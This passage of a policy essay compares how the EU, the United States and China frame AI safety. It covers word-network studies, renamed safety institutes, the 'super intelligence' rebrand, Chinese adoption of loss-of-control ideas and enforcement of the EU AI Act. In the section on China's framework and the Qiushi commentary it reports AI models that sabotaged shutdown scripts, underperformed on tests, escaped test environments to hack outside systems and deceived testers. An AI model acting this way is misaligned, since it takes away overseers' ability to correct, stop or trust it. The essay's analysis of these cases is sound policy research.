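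Guo and Zhang used three main measures. Degree centrality is the share of the other terms in the network that a term is linked to, and they used it to find what each government treats as the central problem. Eigenvector centrality also accounts for how well connected a term's neighbours are, and they used it to find the machinery through which a government acts. To find the words closest to "safety", they used normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which divides the probability that two words share a window by the probability expected if the words were independent, then puts the logarithm of the result on a scale from −1 to 1. A score of 0 means that the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means that they always appear together.

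| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan* (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generation/synthesis (0.484) |
| Closest word to "safety" or *anquan*, by NPMI | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |
| Windows the two words share | 715 | 14 | 128 |

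Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under one name. The EU treats AI as a product that officials must certify, so its policy centres on the inspections a product must pass before it can be sold. American policy treats AI as a system whose performance engineers can improve and whose risks each sector manages for itself. In China, AI is part of the infrastructure of social order, and the state controls it mainly through the content it produces. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability". Policymakers can read each other's texts and even agree on principles, but the same word leads to different procedures in each place, and the paper argues that no technical adjustment can align them.

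The choice of texts weakens the comparison. Guo and Zhang name only three, as examples: the AI Act, Biden's order of October 2023 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The AI Act is a binding law of more than a hundred pages, while the Initiative is a short diplomatic statement for foreign readers, so some of the contrast may come from the type of document. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, about two-thirds of the way through the period studied. The most frequent term in the American network is "automated system", with 209 uses against 151 for "AI". The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Biden's White House published in 2022, used the same term. If the American sample relies heavily on such documents, the network reflects the concerns of an administration that has left office.

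The American result also rests on very few words. "Safety" occurs only 26 times in the American texts. Each use of a word falls into 15 successive windows, and "robustness" appears in exactly 15, so the texts apparently use it once. The same is true of "reliability", the second-closest word. NPMI favours such rare words. "Harm" shares 147 windows with "safety", about ten times as many as "robustness", but gets a lower score. The claim that Americans understand safety as an engineering property may therefore depend on one sentence. The European link between safety and health is much better supported, because it reflects a phrase about health, safety and fundamental rights that recurs throughout the AI Act.

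The published scores also imply about 2,000 windows for all the American texts, although Biden's order alone has many times that many words. Guo and Zhang must have moved the window over a reduced list of policy terms. Fifteen of those terms could span several paragraphs, so words that share a window may not be in the same clause.

*Anquan* also stands out less than the headline figures suggest. The degree scores are all multiples of 1/49, which implies 50 terms in each network, and the full tables show "safety" linked to 14 of the other 49 in all three. *Anquan* comes first in China because the other Chinese terms have fewer links. The usual measure of a bridge is betweenness, the share of shortest paths between other words that run through a given word. *Anquan* scores 0.051, practically the same as American "safety" at 0.050, while the Chinese term for research and development scores 0.298.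 *Anquan* should also have an advantage, because it covers the meanings of two English words that the study counts separately. Guo and Zhang nonetheless call it a "super-node" that alone connects technical terms with political ones.

Even better counts would not show that the approaches are incommensurable. Words that appear together show what a text discusses, but not what a regulator requires or whether two regulators could accept each other's tests. The European texts also use "general-purpose AI" 216 times and "systemic risk" 132 times, so the EU is concerned with more than certified products. Guo and Zhang themselves warn that policy texts describe an ideal and that enforcement may differ.

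Siddiqui and colleagues reached a more hopeful result by reading passages instead of counting words. They coded 44 Chinese and American documents, from governments and companies, in the original languages. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on transparency towards users. They were looking for common ground, did not formally measure whether their coders agreed, and finished before Trump returned to office. Still, their study is better evidence than the word counts on whether the two sides' requirements are comparable, because it examined what developers are asked to do. The word counts lend some support to the narrower claim that "safety" brings different examples to mind in each place.

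### The institutes that dropped "safety"

In 2025 two governments that had promoted the phrase "AI safety" removed it from their institutions' names. On 14 February Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias or freedom of speech, but that its work would not change. Three days earlier Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China and the EU both signed. Critics therefore took the new name as a gesture towards Washington.

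In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He told the center to assess rivals' AI systems and guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules. The administration had come to associate "safety" with censorship and regulation. Siddiqui and colleagues had already noticed early in 2025 that Trump's officials avoided the word.

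The British change from "safety" to "security" almost disappears in translation, because the ordinary Chinese word *anquan* and the German *Sicherheit* cover both. The American change was easy to see in Chinese, because the new name contained neither word. In December 2025 the international network of AI safety institutes, which included the EU and Japan but not China, also dropped "safety" and renamed itself after "measurement, evaluation and science". China had launched an association with "safety" in its English name just as the countries that had made the term popular were dropping it.

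### "Super intelligence"

Trump then renamed the technology. RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reports that he told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "artificial" understated the technology and that he hoped other countries would adopt "super intelligence". A week later he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of AI. The order applies the existing legal definition of AI to the new term and gives Kratsios 60 days to draft a definition for Congress (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

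Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect far beyond the human. The US executive branch now uses the word for AI, which American law defines as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including a program that recommends films. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, which under the new usage would outlaw all AI. California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term, and federal websites use both terms.

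Translation makes the confusion worse. In English, Trump's label differs from the technical term by a space and two capital letters. Chinese has neither, so Chinese media use 超级智能, the established term for hypothetical superintelligence. The headline of Euronews' *Trump ordnet an* (2026) also uses the technical term in German, "Superintelligenz". A scientist and an American official could now interpret a proposal to limit superintelligence differently.

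Guan Jianbin, who heads a research institute under China's State Council, argues in *观察｜从特朗普给AI改名说起* (关, 2026) that the change was meant to weaken discussion of AI's risks and so ease the pressure on Silicon Valley, to seize the power to define the technology, and to create excitement about American leadership with little effort. He also points out that the order applies only to the American government's own documents.

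中国网's *改名“超级智能”也绕不开AI治理* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, describes the term "superintelligence" (超级智能) as a banner under which the White House gathers companies that disagree about safety. For a company, using the term is an easy way to signal political cooperation. When other governments use it, the White House can present this as support for the American approach. The commentary also uses *anquan* broadly, both for the companies' voluntary safety agreement with the White House and, in its closing appeal, for the "common security" of all countries.

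The administration's own website partly supports this suspicion. "Whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set the global standards," according to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. The charge that the name plays down risk is weaker, because in English "superintelligence" is the word that people worried about catastrophe use most. Trump said in December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful". He had promised in September that it would be "safe", which the China News Service translated as *anquan*. His officials avoided the word "safe" in early 2025 but no longer do.

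In Europe, the term "Super Intelligence" drew less reaction than the policy that came with it. In October the United States and 16 other countries, including Germany, Italy and Poland, endorsed the Kyoto Vision, a declaration on using "Super Intelligence" in science, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Seven of the signatories were European, according to Constantin's *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands* (2026). Rønning's *Vitenskapsakademiet ber Norge stå opp mot omstridt Trump-initiativ* (2026) reports from Norway that German research organizations were concerned about political control, academic freedom and money moving away from universities. The signatures are therefore poor evidence that Europeans accept the American view of AI, although the *Global Times* commentary is probably right that Washington can present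 them as such evidence.

### Agreements on ambiguous words

Ambiguous words can help rivals to agree. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which China co-sponsored. The equally official Chinese text uses *anquan* for "safe" but *kekao*, "reliable", for "secure". The difference did no harm, because the resolution mainly encouraged governments to take domestic measures and neither side had to rely on the other's reading. Such texts also keep rivals talking, but they do not guarantee the next agreement. Siddiqui and colleagues note that six months after the Bletchley summit, China did not join the governments' statement at the Seoul summit, although the Chinese developer Zhipu joined the company pledges there.

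Ambiguity does harm when one government has to act on what it thinks the other has promised. Xi's phrase about human control did not support Trump's claim that China shared his hands-off view. The American proposal that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security is riskier. An American official would probably expect to hear about an AI agent that broke into a power company. A Chinese official who applied the 2015 law's definition could also expect warnings about a wave of AI-generated political rumours. Each side could then stay silent about something the other thought it had promised to report, and each would take the silence for bad faith.

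Negotiators could reduce this risk by listing events instead of categories. "An AI system leaves its test environment and enters an outside organization's computers" means much the same in Chinese, English and German. Beijing might still want political content on the list, and Washington would almost certainly refuse, but the two would be arguing about a specific item, which they could leave out. Guo and Zhang also recommend mechanisms for translating between the different systems, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the systems cannot be aligned.

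## How China adapts foreign ideas about frontier AI risk

Descriptions of events are easier to translate than categories, and Chinese regulators have borrowed several from foreign research on loss of control. A box in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that refused to shut down and disabled the script that would have stopped them, models that lowered their performance when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and hacked real systems. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, credits these cases to industry reports and names no company, but they closely resemble foreign ones. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group, found that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown script. Apollo Research in London had already found that one of Anthropic's Claude models deliberately gave wrong answers in a test.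 The hacking case is almost certainly the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

The idea is much older than these tests. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the danger familiar outside computer science. The Bletchley Declaration brought loss of control into diplomacy in November 2023. Three years later an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Acharya's steps of localization describe much of what happened between the declaration and the essay, although some Chinese officials and scientists had worried about the problem before Bletchley.

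### Chinese warnings before Bletchley

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *Shaping AI's Future?*, an article on China's role in AI governance, quotes the plan's promise to study "robot alienation and safety supervision" as common international problems. The Chinese word for alienation, *yihua*, is also the Marxist term for human creations that come to dominate their makers, so the drafters could have reached the idea through their own tradition. Wasil and Durgin translate a blunter warning from 2020 by Fang Binxing, an engineer who led construction of China's internet firewall. Fang wrote that AI systems willing to harm people to defend their own "right to survive" would bring disaster for humanity.

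These statements do not prove that Chinese thinkers came up with the idea independently. A Chinese translation of Bostrom's book came out in 2015, two years before the plan, and Fang's machine fits a standard argument in English-language research that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to avoid shutdown. The general fear probably had several sources. The details in the 2026 framework are much better evidence of borrowing, because a drafter who had not seen reports of foreign tests would be unlikely to think of a disabled shutdown script.

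### Resistance and the Chinese proponents

Acharya expects resistance when a foreign idea threatens the local order. One objection in China was about who gains from the word "frontier". An essay from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley companies as "both sources of danger and essential partners in control". Some Chinese engineers share this suspicion. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who fears the AI race but feels he has to join it. Liu wants the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and he trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to provide that.

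The scientists who made the idea acceptable in China were well respected there. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the top prize in computing, left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004, which made it hard for colleagues to dismiss him as an agent of the West. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Yao and other senior Chinese scientists signed statements with Yoshua Bengio and with Stuart Russell of Berkeley. In 2023 the group asked governments to define red lines and to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Developers would have to show regulators, during training and before release, that their most advanced models would not cross the lines. Siddiqui and colleagues note that a later statement from Beijing included autonomous replication and the deception of regulators among the red lines.

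Other proponents led state-backed laboratories. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* lists Huang Tiejun, head of the Beijing Academy of AI, and Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the scientists most vocal on safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the China AI Safety and Development Association as evidence that safety ideas of international origin can spread across political systems and take a different form in each.

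*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, an older forum post, is much more sceptical. It dismisses Chinese online discussion of AI safety as mostly the work of expatriates translating Western concepts, and warns that a statement in a professor's paper does not show that the country's elite takes the risk seriously. That was a fair warning while the evidence came mainly from professors, but in July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It collected such statements to show that Beijing is willing to cooperate, so its selection leans optimistic, though the quotation is Xi's own.

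### Three versions of the national framework

TC260 has issued a version of its framework every September since 2024. The first version listed loss of control as a future ethical risk, in which AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. The drafters kept the foreign idea almost unchanged and even included self-awareness, which most Western researchers consider unnecessary to the argument. They also warned that AI could help people make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, another forum post, notes that some of the same dangers prompted Western companies to write their own safety policies.

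The 2025 revision made preventing loss of control one of five governing principles. According to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, it also paid more attention to AI's wider consequences, such as effects on employment and ethics. In the 2026 version, TC260 treats part of the loss-of-control problem as a present fault, listing deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing instructions as model defects alongside invented facts. Wen told state television that the change reflects the rise of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves and now affect the physical world (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). In the preface, the drafters add that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating tendency, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction move beyond human control.

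The scientists' proposed remedy had less influence than their diagnosis of the risks. They wanted developers to prove to regulators that a model was safe before releasing it, but TC260's principles put innovation first and offer companies regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with room for mistakes. The principles do call for research into common international rules on catastrophic risk. The framework is not binding, although Wen expects regulators to judge companies against it.

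Chinese policy already required technology to be *anquan kekong*, "safe and controllable", a norm to which the drafters could attach human control. Xi made it one of the four main points of his Shanghai speech, and the framework adopts it as a guiding principle. Control in this tradition includes independence from foreign suppliers as well as the ability to switch a model off. TC260 therefore counts export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk. It also objects to closed models because their makers alone design the safety rules and outsiders cannot easily audit them.

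Both additions suit China, since American companies make the leading closed models and Washington imposes the chip controls. But TC260 also admits that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot fix every copy. China's leading companies mostly offer open models, so the drafters were doing more than listing complaints against the United States.

Existing regulatory habits also shaped the result. In *State, society, and market* (2025), a study of Chinese rules on online content and the protection of minors, Chen and Xu found that officials tend to adapt tools they already have, and that companies and the public help to form the norms. Content control is the most developed of these tools. TC260's 2024 standard for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of sampled questions it should not answer. For models that deceive people or copy themselves,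 the standard calls only for caution, and it is hard to see how a company could fail that requirement.

### The Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledges

In May 2024 China's Zhipu was one of sixteen developers from several countries that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments organized by a Chinese industry alliance.

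| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Severe risks from frontier models | Safety and security of AI in general |
| Testing | Internal and external evaluations, including before release | Safety tests, including simulated attacks |
| Limits | Each company sets thresholds for intolerable risk | No thresholds |
| If safeguards cannot keep risk below the limit | The company will not develop or deploy the model | No rule on stopping |
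| Publication | A safety framework, by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Information about safety measures and a model's limits |
| Further duties | Named responsibilities and resources inside the company | Safety teams, data protection, secure hardware and software, safety research |

The Chinese alliance kept the Seoul commitments on testing and internal organization, and some of those on openness. It added data protection and secure infrastructure, which Chinese cybersecurity law already stressed, and dropped the promise to stop developing or deploying a model if its risks could not be kept below set thresholds. That promise is the most expensive part of the Seoul text, because a company that honoured it might have to abandon a model after paying to train it. The alliance may have left it out to spare its members that cost, or because it thought thresholds for catastrophic risk were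 premature for companies whose models were then behind the American ones. The promise was politically possible for a Chinese company, since Zhipu had already made it in Seoul.

Zhou Bowen's state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory restored the missing part in July 2025, when it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. The framework places models in a green, yellow or red zone and calls for halting development, deployment or both for a model in the red zone. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models and put none of them in the red zone. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and strategic deception, but some reasoning models reached yellow. Most models reached yellow for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out yellow for biological and chemical risks.

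The Shanghai framework is the closest Chinese counterpart to the Western companies' policies. It keeps their thresholds and their rule on stopping, and links its method to a Chinese national standard on risk management as well as to international ones. However, a laboratory's recommendation to halt does not commit Alibaba or DeepSeek to doing so.

### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. After passages on deepfakes, attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, Qing Yuan comes to something "even more alarming". Frontier models show signs of escaping human constraints, and in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. On 27 November the journal's website ran part of the essay, with the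 warning intact, as *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports his judgement with some cautions. Readers may take the warning as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and Qing Yuan does not call for slower development. Some Chinese readers also take the term for "intelligence explosion", *zhineng baofa*, to mean a burst of intelligence in a looser sense, though that fits poorly with the rest of the sentence, which is about machines with their own goals and human survival. Sheehan's claim about the outlet holds up. Chinese scientists had written such things for years, but officials learn from the Party's main theoretical journal what they may safely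 repeat.

The same essay shows what has been added to the idea in China. Qing Yuan blames unnamed countries for treating AI as a security matter, imposing export controls and forming "small circles" outside the UN, and argues that this has destroyed the trust needed for joint risk assessment. Qing Yuan proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, which would delay cooperation on what the essay describes as a threat to human survival.

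A July commentary by Zhong Yan on the *Qiushi* website had made the accusation more directly. It explained the Hugging Face attack with Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips. It quoted the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who told a Shanghai audience in 2025 that the chance of AI escaping control completely was 10 to 20 per cent, and also included the views of the sceptic Yann LeCun. It concluded that Europe regulates too strictly for innovation and that the attack proved America cares too little about safety. Zhong Yan used Western thinkers' theory of the danger to argue for the Chinese model of governance.

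### Who decides what China adapts

In Acharya's theory, local actors adapt foreign norms, but the theory does not explain which of them prevail inside a large state. Qiaochu Zhang takes up that question in *Different fields, different appropriateness?* (2025), using field theory, which the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu developed to study social arenas where people compete over particular stakes under shared rules. Zhang chose China as a hard case because one would expect a centralized state to have a single view of proper AI governance. Zhang finds that views differ across the fields of security, technology and diplomacy, depending on the issues at stake in each field and the actors who dominate it. Competition among these actors shapes the position that China presents abroad.

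The idea of loss of control probably gained ground in China because it was useful in all three fields. Diplomats can use it to argue for a global body and to embarrass Washington when an American model escapes. Laboratories can use it to justify safety research. It also fits the concerns of security officials, who understand control more broadly. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime's security. A duty to stop training a dangerous model would be far less useful, since it would hurt the laboratories and slow the growth that the leadership wants. This explanation applies Zhang's theory to a case that the article's published summary doesn't cover, and it would fail if, for example, the technology ministry had pressed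 for thresholds.

The official texts also show how the top leadership's choice spreads. In Shanghai Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. The sentence reappears almost word for word in the 2026 framework and in *Qiushi*. TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and drafted the framework with one of that agency's technical centres, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). But influence also runs upwards. TC260 had made preventing loss of control a principle in 2025, ten months before Xi's speech in Shanghai.

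Heng Wang, a law professor in Singapore, focuses more on the norms China exports. In *China's Approach to International AI Governance* (Wang, 2025), he argues that China adapted to existing rules when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but practises "selective shaping" in AI. It "uploads" its own norms and institutions to the international level, particularly in areas where it is strong. This corresponds to Acharya's last step, amplification. TC260 publishes its framework in Chinese and English in one document and names WAICO as a place to align rules. Wang's account may also explain why China has promoted the general principle of human control more actively than tests for dangerous capabilities, where American and British institutes had a head start. He considers vagueness a weakness of the Chinese approach, and the principle of human control is vague unless someone specifies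 who checks that it is met.

### Whether Chinese developers test and publish

The strongest objection to all this evidence is that it consists of words. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, gave this objection some support when the 2026 framework came out. He said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks regular professional testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components. An official who is launching a policy has little reason to invent such a gap. The gap is harder to close because China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited in Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

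Enforcement is also "selective and uneven", according to *State of AI Safety in China*, a 2025 report cited in *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail. The report found that the two leading regulators enforce the rules in campaigns that follow the priorities of the moment. A company that expects campaigns has good reason to prepare for this year's target, which has usually been content.

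The companies have published little about safety. Zhipu had published no safety framework when the Seoul deadline passed in February 2025, though several signatories outside China missed it too. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek a failing grade for safety. The institute noted that it was grading companies on self-governance and information sharing, which are less common among Chinese firms because they already work under state regulation. The grades may therefore reflect foreign standards for judging safety more than the safety of the models. Two months later DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in *Nature*. These mostly measured harmful content and resistance to users who try to get round the safeguards, and provided little evidence about loss of control.

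Some developers are also pursuing the capability that worries TC260. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". This shows that the framework's warning has not yet changed what leading companies aim for, though it doesn't prove that Chinese companies are especially insincere, since American laboratories have similar ambitions. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks when Anthropic's researchers warned in September 2026 that AI could escape control and wipe out humanity. But the government has not asked companies to slow down, and Rao reports that Beijing rejected American calls to slow development.

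The Chinese government has made some practical preparations as well as declarations. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* reports that the 2025 national emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, and infers that Chinese officials think AI could soon cause mass casualties. The inference is shaky, because an *anquan* (safety or security) incident could also be a large data leak. Rules for AI agents may matter more. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that the government is writing some to keep users in control of decisions.

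In November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. The Seoul signatories had also agreed to assess risks across the life cycle, and TC260 already advises companies to build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal. The promised legislation could make such practices mandatory. Regulators would then have to decide how a developer shows that an agent will stop when told to, and whether a model that fails can still be sold.

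## How Washington and Beijing read Europe's AI Act

Chinese regulators have yet to decide whether a developer may sell a model that fails a safety test. The European Union settled the question in its AI Act of 2024, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to keep a general-purpose model off a market of about 450 million people. A government that controls entry to a rich market can spread a safety rule without norm entrepreneurs or insider proponents to persuade others that the rule is right, as long as companies want to sell there.

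### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the "Brussels effect" and described two forms of it. In the de facto form, a company changes its product to satisfy EU law and sells the same version everywhere, because making two versions costs more. In the de jure form, other countries pass laws like the EU's. Companies that already comply may lobby for such laws so that their domestic rivals bear the same costs, and a small ministry may find it easier to adapt an existing law than to write its own.

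*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) illustrates the de jure form with the right to be forgotten in the Philippines' Data Privacy Act, which it links to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). But the Philippine act dates from 2012, four years before the EU adopted the GDPR, so its drafters presumably worked from the 1995 European directive. Such copying can take a long time, and the AI Act is only two years old.

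South Korea and Colorado have passed laws that resemble the AI Act. South Korea's, in force since January 2026, sets duties for "high-impact" AI. Colorado's, passed in 2024 and then postponed, uses the European vocabulary of high-risk systems, developers and deployers. When Trump ordered his officials in December 2025 to identify "onerous" state AI laws, he singled out Colorado's, so his opposition to the European approach is partly aimed at laws within the United States.

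The de facto Brussels Effect depends on Bradford's five conditions: a large market, regulators able to enforce, strict rules, customers who cannot move elsewhere, and a product that is hard to split into regional versions. Frontier AI meets the last condition only in part. Training is so expensive that no company will train a separate model for Europe, and a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, done to satisfy Brussels, also covers users elsewhere. But a company can easily block European users. Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. When Italy's privacy authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the Chinese company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

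Compliance for the sake of sales is therefore weak evidence of a norm, since a company that tests only because the law requires it could stop when the law changes. Compliance may still create a habit, which Finnemore and Sikkink list among the ways officials come to follow a norm without thinking. A company that has hired a testing team and built its release schedule around the team's work has begun to form such a habit.

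### The parts that travel

The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to systems whose output people use in the EU. It sorts uses of AI into tiers by risk and sets separate rules for general-purpose models.

| Part of the Act | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | No harmful manipulation, social scoring or certain biometric identification | February 2025; ban on AI-made intimate images from December 2026 |
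| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | December 2027, or August 2028 inside regulated products |
| Transparency | Chatbots identify themselves as AI, and deployers label deepfakes | August 2026 |
| All general-purpose models | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training content | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 |
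| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Assessment and reduction of large-scale risks | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 |

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Chun and colleagues report that this threshold was a compromise between the 10^24 and 10^26 that opposing sides in the negotiations wanted. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale risks. A single duty thus covers most of what the three powers separately mean by AI safety.

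The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out procedures for meeting the Act's duties on general-purpose models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral signed. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No leading Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

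xAI's choice is informative because it separates the objections. The company accepted the part about catastrophic risk and called the copyright rules an overreach. Google signed but also complained about copyright, and about the exposure of trade secrets. Resistance to the Code was to a large extent resistance to paying for or disclosing training data, and the safety chapter got off comparatively lightly.

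### What the Commission can now do

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand information from companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this the foundation of the office's other powers. Companies that do not answer or that mislead the office face fines. If the information is insufficient, or if the Act's panel of 60 independent experts issues an alert about a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. For breaches, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

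The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) shows how intrusive an evaluation could be. Inspectors may ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model), and every level of access that the company's own employees have. They may also require the company to switch off logging of their activity. In urgent cases the Commission can block a model on preliminary evidence of a breach, before opening formal proceedings. It must give a company at least 21 days to reply to its preliminary findings.

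The Commission's powers under the AI Act go much further than the American arrangement, in which companies choose whether to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. It is less certain whether the Commission can use these powers well. In June 2026, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Those 40 people would be inspecting companies that employ thousands.

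### The American reading: burden and trade barrier

American officials complain that European rules slow innovation and that Europe uses them to take money from American companies. Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology firms. Ten days later, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital rules.

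The Trump administration challenged the AI rules directly in April 2025, when the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to argue against the draft Code. After that it mostly targeted other laws. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In December the US Trade Representative's office named European companies that could face retaliation, including Mistral.

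The dispute sharpened in July 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, reported that members of Congress wanted an investigation of the Digital Markets Act, on competition, and the Digital Services Act, on online platforms. On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the first of these laws. Trump announced the investigation a day later. As Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, reported, he wrote that the United States "is not a 'PIGGYBANK' for Europe" and predicted a substantial tariff. He invoked Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president penalize "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" foreign practices. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the EU's fines on Google alone exceeded 2 per cent of the Union's budget, according to 冯 (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*

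None of this was about AI safety, but enforcement of the AI Act began nine days after Trump's post, under the same Commission and with the same kind of penalty, a fine based on a percentage of turnover. American AI companies could expect Trump to treat a fine under the AI Act as he had treated Google's, whatever the fine was for.

The American position is hard to classify under the test for sorting reactions to a norm. If the core claim is that developers should prevent catastrophic harm, Washington accepts it and disputes who may inspect and punish American companies, which is applicatory contestation. Officials who regard model weights as strategic assets would have a serious argument against handing them to a foreign authority with logging turned off. But if the core claim is that the law should compel developers to be careful, Vance's preference for working with companies over regulating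 them comes close to rejecting it. The administration has used the two arguments interchangeably, but has made the trade argument more loudly.

### The Chinese reading: a source of categories

Chinese legal scholars have used the Act as source material. Two groups wrote unofficial drafts of a national AI law while the EU was finishing the Act. In August 2023, a team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, published a "model law". Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and colleagues at other universities published a "scholars' draft" in March 2024.

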